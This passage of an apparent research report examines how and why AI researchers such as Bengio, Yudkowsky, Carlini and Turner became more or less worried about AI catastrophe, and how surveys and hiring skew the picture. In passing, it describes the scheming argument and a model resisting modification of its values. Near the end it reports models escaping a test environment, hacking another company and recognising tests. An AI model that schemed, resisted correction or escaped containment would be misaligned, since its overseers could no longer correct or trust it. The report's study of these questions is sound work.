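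When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that such reasoning required ingredients that existing systems lacked, but GPT-4's progress probably came mainly from more computing power, longer training and better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply those ingredients. If existing designs had come so far without it, human-level AI could be close. By August 2023 he was 90% confident that it was 5 to 20 years away.

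Period change can explain only part of this. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical AI researcher's forecast moved only 13 years earlier, to 2047. Even the latest date in Bengio's new range, about 2043, came before that, although his "human-level AI" may be a lower bar than what other researchers were forecasting.

His account is also evidence that reading the arguments isn't always enough to change a sceptic's mind. Bengio read Russell's book-length version in 2019 and carried on as before. Severin Field suggests that scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but Bengio turned to that literature in earnest only after ChatGPT had shaken him, so in his case worry led to familiarity. The case for urgent concern needs two premises, that very capable AI would be hard to control and that it may arrive soon. Russell's book may have convinced him of the first, with little practical effect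 until ChatGPT convinced him of the second.

Bengio attributes much of the delay to psychology. Most people want to think of themselves as good and their work as useful, so they dismiss the thought that it could be destructive, or accept reassuring arguments against it. He writes that he was himself "somehow looking the other way" earlier. According to TIME, he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, and he wrote in another essay that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry" (his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* sets out the arguments he was testing). Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for his change of view, since he wanted the conclusion to be false.

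Still, calling Bengio's former doubts "resistance" assumes that his new view is right. Given the systems of 2019, it was reasonable to expect human-level AI to be far off, and Bengio may be judging that expectation too harshly in hindsight. He acknowledges that biases probably still affect his thinking and asks people on both sides to look for the emotions behind their certainty.

By Bengio's account, the arguments he had once used to dismiss the risk were still common among AI researchers in 2023, so conformity to the field as a whole would have kept him unworried. His closer circle was more mixed. In his essay, he relies on Hinton's argument about digital hardware and thanks David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who had studied in Montreal and worried about AI risk for years. Being persuaded by Hinton's argument counts as learning, but knowing that a fellow pioneer had gone public may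 also have made the conclusion easier to accept. Bengio's account is not enough to separate these two influences.

Second-hand reports add further errors. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeats the claim in a BBC headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing good through science. Anyone using news coverage to classify conversions would have recorded more despair than he expressed.

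In October 2025, Bengio was still warning that AI could cause human extinction (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). But by January 2026, his own new research had made him more optimistic, according to *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026).

His conversion counts as entry selection for AI safety but not for AI research. He became worried 37 years after he began AI research, but before he made AI safety the centre of his work. A survey of the views AI safety researchers held when they entered the field would therefore correctly record him as already worried. The same is true of any established AI researcher who moves into safety because of a change of mind, so a high level of entry selection in AI safety is compatible with a great deal of learning in AI.

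### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky reversed his view two decades earlier, before there were impressive chatbots to react to. In 2000, he co-founded an institute to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as soon as possible. He is now best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. He described the reversal in a series of posts in September 2008.

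Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalls an upbringing that made it hard for him even to consider that a technology's dangers might outweigh its benefits. The next stage was a philosophical argument. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which the site Read the Sequences reproduces, he reconstructs how his 1997 self reasoned that building superintelligence must be right:

- If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't count against building superintelligence.
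- If life does have a meaning, people have failed to agree on what it is, and a much greater intelligence could work it out.
- Building superintelligence is therefore the right choice in the only case where choices matter.

On this reasoning, a superintelligence would wipe out humanity only if that was the right thing to do. The argument depends on the assumption that a mind clever enough to discover what is right would also act on it. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, because a machine could be extremely good at achieving goals that have nothing to do with morality. By his account, he at first treated making AI safe as a precaution in case his theory of morality was wrong, and only later abandoned the theory.

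This history is hard to explain as period change, because no striking new AI system or wave of public alarm pushed everyone the same way in those years. Socialization into a worried profession is also unlikely, since AI safety hardly existed as a profession. Yudkowsky did discuss the future of technology online with other enthusiasts, some of whom took its dangers seriously, but he couldn't have picked up the view from an established group of AI safety colleagues, as a new recruit could today.

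Entry selection has a larger role than his reversal suggests. He changed his mind about whether superintelligence would be good, but he had believed since before he founded the institute that it was possible and that it mattered more than almost anything else. Most people who hear either version of his argument never ask whether a superintelligence would be kind, because they don't expect one to exist.

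One reason for caution is that the posts belong to a long series meant to teach people to reason better, and each mistake in the story illustrates a lesson. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the start of his real training in rationality to the day he realized how badly he had gone wrong. Telling a life as a sequence of lessons is bound to emphasize arguments over accident or friendship. Yudkowsky's essays from the 1990s can confirm that he was enthusiastic about superintelligence, but not why he stopped.

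### Nicholas Carlini

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher who studies attacks on AI systems, checked his memory against his own record. He left Google in March 2025, and in the week before he started at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he wrote two long posts on how his views had changed.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) looked back at his own talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models, which he had regarded as toys with no practical use. He kept that opinion through the major advances of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. When people told him that PaLM could explain jokes, he thought it was cute and waited for something useful.

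He also names the beliefs that failed. He had been sure that a system trained only to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or build an internal model of the world. Later systems wrote coherently at far greater length. Because this evidence contradicts the reason he gives for his old view, learning explains his change of mind more convincingly than if he had only said that progress impressed him. Readers can check his account of the old view against the talks.

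The talks are better evidence of what Carlini thought AI could do than of how dangerous he thought it was. The evidence about danger is his recollection, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), of a dinner OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss the implications of GPT-2. He attended as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reason, since the model was harmless only because it was incompetent. Other guests could presumably confirm which side he took.

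Carlini became worried about AI, but mainly about fraud, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power. He considered extinction less likely than any of these and expected it later, if at all. He described himself as the naysayer among San Francisco's alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the average programmer would think him crazy for expecting so much of language models. Anyone counting converts would have to decide whether to include people like him, and that decision could easily change the result.

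Unusually, Carlini's views can be compared over time, because he wrote about the same questions again after eight months at Anthropic. In *Are large language models worth it?* (November 2025), he told readers that he stood to gain financially from the success of language models and that this should affect how they read him. He now spent about half of his working time on risks he would once have called science fiction, such as AI systems that automate cyberattacks or help people make biological weapons. Yet he still mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, and he thought the *AI 2027* scenario was quite unlikely.

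Anthropic's founders were concerned about catastrophic risk from the start, so socialization there should have moved him towards their view. But his published opinion of extinction risk had barely changed, at least over eight months. His general worry about AI also cannot have come from working at Anthropic, because he described it before his first day. He had already accepted the job by then, though, and someone about to join a company has a motive to find its concerns sensible. His stated reasons for the move, as Willison summarizes them in *Career Update*, included frustration over obstacles to publishing at Google DeepMind and the need for fast progress on safety.

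Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reports the same order of events. He writes in *On being wrong about AI* that he changed his mind about AI's prospects during the pandemic, once he saw evidence that a revolution in generative AI was imminent, and then took a job at OpenAI working on safety. If both men have the order right, their employers recruited people who had already changed their minds. For the employers that is entry selection, although the change came after the men had entered AI or computer science.

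Carlini (2024) also suggests a way to make future accounts more reliable. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, he points out that people in a fast-moving field find it hard to remember what they thought impossible a few years ago. He built a web application where people can record forecasts and later compare them with what happened. He also recommends committing in advance to statements of the form "if AI can do this, I will change my mind about that". A researcher who did both would have a record, made before the outcome was known, of what they believed and what evidence ought to change their mind. If their view then changed without that evidence, other causes would deserve a closer look.

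### Changes outside the field

Hinton, Bengio and Carlini all became more worried as language models improved. People outside the field could see the same improvement, and two writers without careers in AI safety also became more worried. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith says he is much more worried about AI killing people than he was three years earlier. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) traces a blogger's shift from excitement about AI to extreme concern, and gives the earlier belief on each topic and the reason for abandoning it.

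People who had spent years in AI safety also became more worried. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of it in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Selection at entry cannot explain that change, but working in the field may not explain it either, because outsiders were also becoming more worried.

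Public news adds to the field effect only if researchers react to it more strongly than they would have outside the field. Bengio understood better than most people how little the design of language models had changed from one version to the next, which could have made GPT-4 more alarming to him than to an ordinary user. To find out how much his training mattered, one could compare him with an eminent scientist from another discipline who tried ChatGPT that same winter and whose earlier opinion of AI is on record.

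## Researchers who became less worried

A *deconversion* is a researcher's lasting move away from serious concern about AI catastrophe. The five questions about conversions apply here too, and researchers' memories of deconversions are no more reliable. What the person still believes matters more here than it does for converts, because some well-known critics of the case for catastrophe have rejected one argument for it and remain quite worried, while others may never have been worried.

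### Alex Turner

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, began to worry about AGI when few computer scientists took it seriously. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater* (2025), Turner recalls that his first doctoral adviser thought AGI was centuries away, and that nobody else in his programme worked on its dangers. He changed advisers and spent his doctorate on whether AI systems would seek power, proving theorems about when instrumental convergence occurs. He can't have picked up the worry from his department, but he was also active on online forums where many people were already worried.

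Turner's doubts began in early 2022, near the end of his doctorate and before he joined Google DeepMind. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, suggested to him that people and trained AI systems acquire many values, each tied to particular situations, instead of one goal that they pursue at any cost. If so, an AI whose values match ours imperfectly would not necessarily be disastrous. Turner at first resisted believing that Pope might be right, because thinking that anyone could solve the problem didn't seem sceptical enough. He seems to have avoided good news about AI, much as Bengio writes that he once avoided bad news.

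Two years later Turner set out his objections in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. His main target was an argument about scheming, which means that an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. The argument goes as follows:

- An AI with almost any hidden long-term goal has a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour keeps it in use until it can act on that goal.
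- Only a few goals would make an AI behave well sincerely.
- There are therefore many more possible schemers than sincere AIs, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Turner, drawing on work by Pope and Nora Belrose, replies that the same reasoning would prove neural networks never learn anything general. For any set of training sums, the rules that fit those sums but give wrong answers to others vastly outnumber the rules that add correctly. Yet networks trained on a small number of sums do learn to solve new ones. Training doesn't pick at random from every rule that fits, so counting the rules is a poor way to predict what it will produce.

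Readers disagreed about how much this achieved. One called the post "deeply confused". Another objected that the argument's main proponents had never meant to count possibilities in that way. A third agreed that simply enlarging the language models of the day would probably not produce a schemer, but put the chance that it would nearer 5% than 0.1%, and did not find that very reassuring.

Turner had also limited his claim to models that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive light correction from human feedback. When a reader asked about training an AI by trial and error for a very long time, until it pursues goals across many kinds of situation, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". Another reader pointed out that developers had already started using trial and error to train models on long chains of reasoning. Turner's reassurance therefore weakens as developers move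 towards the kind of training he left out.

He remains worried, and wishes the AI boom had never happened. In his 2025 talk he put the chance of human extinction from AGI at 10% or more, which he called a gut feeling. He doesn't think making an AI prioritize the goals its developers intend is a hard computer science problem. But he fears that companies will neglect safety as they race each other, that authoritarian governments will use superintelligence, and that nobody can test today's safety methods on superintelligent systems before such systems exist.

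Turner's estimate is at least twice the median among AI authors in 2023, and it is compatible with the 10% to 20% that Hinton has given. One of the best-known critics of the arguments for catastrophe may therefore agree with Hinton, the best-known convert, about how likely catastrophe is. By the definition above, Turner is not a deconvert. He did give up arguments he had spent years on, and he now regards thousands of hours of his work on power-seeking as misdirected. That is a hard conclusion for a researcher to reach, so he is unlikely to have reached it out of convenience.

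Turner is easy to misclassify from short public statements. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Alex Turner*, he wrote that AI "will go very wrong by default". He was already at Google DeepMind by then, but the profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he has since dropped that view or holds it alongside his criticisms.

### Critics who may never have been worried

Belrose and Pope are more optimistic than Turner. In their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quotes them as calling it "a tail risk worth considering". Part of their argument is that developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network, and can test it in as many situations as they like. Parents and employers, by comparison, influence people through rewards,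 punishments and persuasion, and can't look inside their heads. Byrnes, a safety researcher who is much more pessimistic, welcomed the essay as a productive contribution but disputed its arguments.

An estimate of 1% is low for people who work on AI safety, but it does not show that Belrose or Pope ever gave a higher one. Counting either as a deconvert would require an earlier statement of serious concern. The same problem arises with Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was once research director at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2010 Goertzel publicly rejected the institute's central claim, that an advanced AI built without a guarantee of safety would very probably destroy humanity. His former job does not show that he once accepted this claim, since people can work for an organization while privately disagreeing with its central belief.

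### Matthew Barnett

Matthew Barnett spent years discussing AI risk on safety and effective altruism forums, and in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he started in 2020, includes a summary from April 2024 of the ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less likely to support heavy regulation. By then he was already spending a significant amount of his time arguing against the case for AI risk. He held these views about a year before he started the company, so they are more likely to have led him to start it than to have come from his financial stake in it.

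The company could still have changed his views afterwards. A critic on a forum compared a comment Barnett had written in 2023 with what he and his co-founders were writing in 2025. The critic thought the forecast was much the same, but Barnett now approved of what he had once hoped to prevent. Barnett replied that his views had changed on several questions, though by less than the critic supposed. They disagreed even though both had the old comment to refer to, so a written record is not always enough to establish how much someone's views have changed.

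Barnett's current position rests partly on values. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (January 2026), he supports faster AI development mainly because it would benefit billions of people alive today, for example through quicker medical progress and greater prosperity. Someone could accept that reasoning and still think the risk of catastrophe is considerable, because a long delay would also lead to deaths. A survey that covered only probabilities could therefore miss a large change in what a person wants done.

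Barnett considers it extremely unlikely that all intelligent life from Earth will die out in the next several decades, but he counts AIs as intelligent life. His claim would still hold if AIs replaced humanity, which would be an extinction-level catastrophe in the sense used in this report. His statement therefore can't be converted into an estimate comparable with Turner's 10%.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett reports that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company. By his account, the insult was for starting the company rather than for his opinions, but others who were having doubts could have read it as a warning about both.

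### Arguments people no longer accept

Some people drop the arguments that first worried them without leaving the field. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, a research engineer who spent two years on DeepMind's safety team admits taking several arguments for granted when considering a career in AI safety. The engineer now thinks those arguments are false, and had expected the field to make much more sense from the inside, but it mostly didn't. If many researchers entered this way, they might be just as worried years later, though for different reasons, and survey averages would miss much of what they had learned.

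Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, is also sceptical of the usual arguments. When Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, they discussed an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to protect its existing values from modification. Many people found the result alarming, but Shah thinks the model was arguably doing what its training had taught it to do. He expects researchers to foresee most problems, although he accepts that some risk remains when AIs first become powerful enough to take over.

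*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes a clearer case of deconversion. The writer read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of highly capable AI, when it came out, adopted its outlook "almost by default", and for years regarded superintelligence as the greatest threat to humanity. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed the writer's mind. The essay borrows many examples from Brett Hall's later, long critique of the *AI 2027* scenario, so a reader would probably credit Hall with the change, but the writer says that Deutsch's work had already been persuasive.

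The writer attributes the old belief to habit and the new one to argument. Bengio, who moved in the opposite direction, similarly attributes his earlier calm to psychology and his present worry to evidence. People who change their minds in either direction tend to explain it this way, because they don't think they picked up their current opinion by default. Comparing the reasons given by the two groups would therefore make socialization look like a cause of whichever view each group had abandoned.

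Whether a smaller change counts depends on how it is measured. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, a forum member reports that their rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from about 5% to 1%, though they still call AI "probably a very serious issue". This fall is much smaller in percentage points than a rise from 10% to 30%, but larger in odds, which change by a factor of 5.2 rather than 3.9. If an analyst counts only changes of at least ten percentage points, someone who starts at 5% can be counted as becoming more worried but never as becoming less worried.

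### A researcher who did not convert

Perhaps most people who encounter the arguments for AI risk do not clearly change their views, and people seldom write about that. One exception is *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), in which Ada, a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in machine learning, describes several years of trying to decide what she thought. Her professors and colleagues treated catastrophic AI as science fiction, while her friends in effective altruism, a movement she had come to love, increasingly treated it as a priority.

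Ada first avoided the question, telling people that she didn't know enough to have an opinion, and later that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway. Then she noticed that others were relying on her. One friend had become less worried because Ada, who worked in AI, seemed unworried. In 2021 she decided to read until she either agreed or could say exactly where she disagreed.

After reading *Superintelligence*, she took AI risk less seriously than before, partly because one of the book's proposals involved the values of AIs created by aliens in other universes. She liked Russell's *Human Compatible* much more, and concluded from it that people could study the problem sensibly but that it was still far from practical relevance. When she asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always thought AI risk was important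 and had started reading for that reason, which is entry selection, at least in one circle of friends. But she also found three people with a background in machine learning who had been convinced after encountering the arguments, and all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply.

Ada then took an online course in AI safety. She became more talkative as it went on, and her friends' comments on her views grew kinder, so an observer would have thought the course was working. But she felt relief after each meeting, as if the others had failed to notice something. She realized that she had been taking part in a "me but AI safety compatible" mode, in which she used the right slang, made fewer objections about what real systems can do and spoke of safety as something "we" should work on. Discussion changed the opinions she expressed in this mode but not her own intuitions, so her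 answers to a questionnaire at the end of the course could easily have suggested that she had been persuaded.

She was also afraid of concluding that AI risk did not matter, because that would mean a movement she trusted to reason carefully had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. If she concluded that it did matter, she would probably change jobs and work on it alongside people she admired. She wrote that she would be better off emotionally if she could press a button and be convinced of the risk. Bengio, by contrast, wanted to believe that there was nothing to worry about. Neither of them reached the conclusion they had reason to want.

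The course and the reading taught her to explain why a sufficiently intelligent machine would not automatically adopt human values, a point that her own university's popular online course got wrong. She thought that building a safe, powerful AI would be very hard, and she wondered why safety researchers believed it was possible. But she was fairly sure that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would not produce AGI by itself. Her remaining doubts were largely about whether such systems would arrive, so better arguments about how they would behave could not remove those doubts.

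Relevant expertise, two of the standard books and a course still had not given her a settled view by the end. Her account predates ChatGPT, the system that changed Bengio's mind, so it is not evidence of what she thinks now.

### What a collection of stories can prove

A single story can disprove a sweeping claim. Turner knows the arguments about power-seeking as well as almost anyone, so it can't be true that people reject the standard case only because they haven't engaged with it. Stories can also reveal causes that a survey designer wouldn't think to ask about, such as Ada's fear of one of the answers.

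Published accounts cannot show how common each kind of change is. In an invented example, 50 researchers become worried about AI catastrophe and 20 become less worried. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second publish their stories, readers see ten stories of the first kind and one of the second. They may conclude that researchers who change their minds nearly always become more worried, although the true ratio is 2.5 to 1.

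The ratio of published stories equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two publication rates. Here that is 2.5 × 4 = 10. Changing only the willingness to publish gives very different impressions of the same 1,000 people:

| Share of converts who publish | Share of deconverts who publish | Conversion stories | Deconversion stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 5% | 10 | 1 |
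| 5% | 20% | 2.5 on average | 4 |

In the last row, readers would think that worry was fading, even though 30 more people had become worried than had stopped worrying. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. If each of the 20 deconverts independently has a 5% chance of publishing, there is a 36% chance that none does, and readers might then think that deconversions never happen.

The other 930 researchers did not change their minds, and hardly any of them will write about it, because hearing the arguments and keeping the same view doesn't make much of a story. Ada wrote her account because being undecided troubled her.

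Nobody appears to have measured the publication rates, and they probably differ between venues. In the wider field and the press, researchers who become worried get more attention, at least when they are famous. A pioneer who warns that his life's work could end in disaster is front-page news, while a little-known researcher who stops worrying has returned to the majority view and attracts little notice. Less eminent researchers who become worried may also keep quiet. Ada expected that most of her friends outside effective altruism would not take her seriously if she became convinced. The public record of conversions among AI researchers therefore probably overrepresents famous people like Hinton and underrepresents people at the start of their careers.

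Worry about AI is common on safety forums, and a well-argued dissent stands out. Readers there thanked Pope warmly for *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, and one asked for more such posts from people outside the community who had machine learning experience. Barnett's 2024 summary of his reasons for optimism has a score of 134 from readers' votes. The designer of Ada's course praised her account and rewrote a passage in the curriculum that she had criticized.

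However, only people who publish receive votes and thanks. Ada was afraid of posting her account, and worried that nobody would want to work with her later if she had voiced her doubts. Critics may also publish elsewhere. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered Yudkowsky's case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they published on their company's website. A reader who liked the essay reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum two months later, so someone who searched only that forum for criticism at the end of 2025 would have missed it.

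Many of the published critics, Turner among them, are still concerned about AI. This could be partly because people who drop an argument but stay in the community have an audience and a motive for writing about it. People who stop worrying altogether and lose interest in AI risk have little reason to write an essay for a forum they no longer read, and may have left without writing one. Finding them would require starting from a list of people rather than from published essays.

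## Measuring who comes in and who leaves

A study that starts from a list of people would need data on what each person believed before joining the field and a way to find those who left.

### Records of belief before entry

The most reliable record of newcomers' views is a confidential survey on the first day of an introductory course. Everyone answers the same question at the same time, including people who will soon lose interest, and sounding worried doesn't help anyone get a job. Some students will already have read a book or two about AI risk, so even a first-day survey can miss the views they started with. But they will have had less time to learn which answers are welcome than Ada had by the end of her course.

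Application forms rank second. They are also dated, and they cover people the employer rejected. However, applicants for a safety job can guess which answer an employer would like. An applicant who gives an exaggerated figure, then comes to believe it after two years in the job, would seem not to have changed.

Dated posts come third. Later opinions cannot alter them, but few people publish their views on AI before they work on it, and those who do are probably more interested than most. One of the few is Marais (2026), the web designer whose interest began with a video about *AI 2027*. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* described that change in June 2026, while Marais was still trying to enter the field. The post is good evidence of Marais's concern that June, but it relies on memory for late 2025, when the video appeared in Marais's recommendations. Readers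 also cannot convert "concerned" into a probability such as 10% or 40%.

Remembered views are the least reliable, but for people who entered the field ten years ago they may be all that is left.

Most of these errors make entrants look more worried before entry than they were. Applicants exaggerate their concern, memories drift towards present opinions, and some surveys come after the first book. A study based on such records would therefore be more convincing if it found only a small gap before entry than if it found a large one.

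### What existing surveys asked

Groups that train and support newcomers have collected plenty of data, mostly to improve their services. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers two of these surveys. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, asked them what information they lacked, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety. The question about help was answered by 89 people in industry and 31 in academia. The other survey, about an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, had 61 respondents. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course, and two planned to seek funding. The published results of both surveys are about careers and don't include people's estimates of risk from before they took an interest in the subject.

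Even the 2021 survey reached many people after they had heard the arguments for AI safety. Someone who had worked on it estimated, from the timing of replies, that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Researchers who have not yet heard the arguments would provide a cleaner baseline. They used to be common, since only 39% of the nearly 100 researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. But few such people ever join AI safety. If one in a hundred did, a survey would need 5,000 respondents to include 50 who would later join.

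Some of the most relevant data is unpublished. In a comment on the analysis, another group offered to share its results privately. It had measured attitudes before and after two Alignment Jams, which are short AI safety research events, and had surveyed 70 people in depth about the arguments for AI risk. The comment sums up this last survey as "what converted you", a question that suits people who changed their minds better than people who had always been worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched 89 people's answers from before and after a Harvard event, but it covers a single evening rather than a career.

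Interviews leave more room for personal history. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer spoke to 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The standard questions covered how AI might develop, what could go wrong, what to do about it and what mistakes the field had made, but not what the experts had believed before joining the field. The interviewer acknowledged that everyone approached was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI posed an existential risk.

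In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, and to 7 people who ran organizations or worked on recruitment. The professionals' motives included concern about catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience on problems that mattered, and a sense of responsibility that parenthood or working close to AI had strengthened. Some of them were therefore worried before they had a job in AI safety, but the published account gives no probabilities and no dates for when the worry began. Most of the 18 had also come forward after an earlier article about careers in AI safety, so they already knew something about the subject.

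Even basic facts about the workforce are hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gathered every post and document on hiring that its author could find in late April 2026, and concluded that the only sources available were often outdated or unreliable.

No published result from any of these projects pairs an entrant's estimate of risk before joining with the same person's estimate years later.

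### Selection by employers and funders

People who want to work in AI safety also have to be hired, and one organization in the 2026 interviews had received 670 applications for a single job. The gap before entry therefore has two sources, because applicants differ from people who never apply and successful applicants differ from rejected ones.

An employer can widen the gap without asking candidates about risk. Five of the people on the hiring side described screening candidates for their values, but their questions tested how familiar candidates were with the community, such as which events and programmes they had attended and how fluently they used its vocabulary. People who have spent years in that community probably share more of its opinions than other applicants do.

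In the invented example from the start of this report, outsiders averaged 6% before the period began, and future entrants averaged 18%. Suppose 500 people apply for seven jobs. Half know the community well and average 20%, and the other half are new to it and average 6%, so applicants average 13% overall. If six of the jobs go to typical members of the first half and one to a typical member of the second, the people hired average 18%. Applicants' own choices then account for 7 of the 12 points between outsiders and entrants, and employers' choices account for the other 5, but a survey of new employees would show only the total.

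Some of this selection may be sensible, since a person who thinks a problem is imaginary may not work on it well. But the selection still affects how much weight the staff's agreement deserves.

Long recruitment processes may select for worry too. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An applicant who thinks the risk of extinction is 30% has more reason to tolerate that than one who thinks it is 3%. Seven of the professionals said they had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable. It is not known whether they were less worried than those who persisted or just had less money.

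Funders also affect who can keep trying to enter the field. Three of the interviewees had won career-transition grants or paid fellowships, but unpaid and poorly paid early work favours people with savings or support at home. Having money has no obvious connection to opinions about AI, so this filter may change the field's average view less than screening for values does.

MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to learn about skills gaps and obstacles to hiring. People in those positions could also say whether sceptical opinions count against an applicant.

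### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he accused both of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) points out that many of the best-known researchers to leave AI companies with a public warning had worked on safety. Coxon, however, had spent his career making models more capable. Companies are unlikely to have hired him because he feared AI, so he seems to have changed his view during his career.

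The interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted, doesn't make clear when Coxon became worried. He said that he definitely regretted his work, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He also said it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong, which could describe someone who had accepted the danger long before he felt it. CTV News reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he considered it more cautious than OpenAI, so at least some of his concern predated his last job. Without an estimate from 2023, nobody can tell whether his estimate of the risk rose, say from 2% to 30%, or stayed at 20% while he lost patience.

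He said he left because progress was speeding up and was not under control. Some of his evidence was public, such as OpenAI's models breaking out of a test environment and hacking another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. Other evidence came from his work, where models knowing they were being tested was "just a daily fact", as he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected competition to force companies to cut corners.

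His colleagues may also have influenced him. By his account, people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded and employed many more people who were there only for the money or had not thought about the stakes. But he spent just four months at Anthropic, and he had chosen it partly for its caution.

Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, but he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That sacrifice makes it more likely that his warning was sincere. Some critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful, which is a poor explanation for a warning from someone who gave up those shares. His sacrifice doesn't show when or why he became worried.

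In his resignation thread, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". If that is true, public statements understate how worried these people are. A resignation can then look like a change of mind when the person only now feels free to speak, as Hinton did when he left Google.

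Several researchers supported him in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine people, including Coxon, who had warned of the danger within 72 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would need a lot of luck.

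Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But Turner had already put the risk at 10% or more in 2025, while arguing that several standard arguments for catastrophe were wrong. So people can endorse Coxon's warning without having changed their minds, and without being nearly as worried as the median safety leader, who put the risk at 25%. The list also leaves out anyone who didn't speak up, and colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to.

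Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, made a more testable claim. He wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), though this was his impression rather than a survey result. Among AI authors in 2023, by contrast, those with more years in their field were less likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Senior staff at an AI company may be more concerned because they know more about unreleased models, which would be learning. But they may also have joined when the company was small and attracted mainly worried people, or the unworried may have left before reaching senior posts.

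### Employees who stayed

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave a similar report on people who were still at the companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

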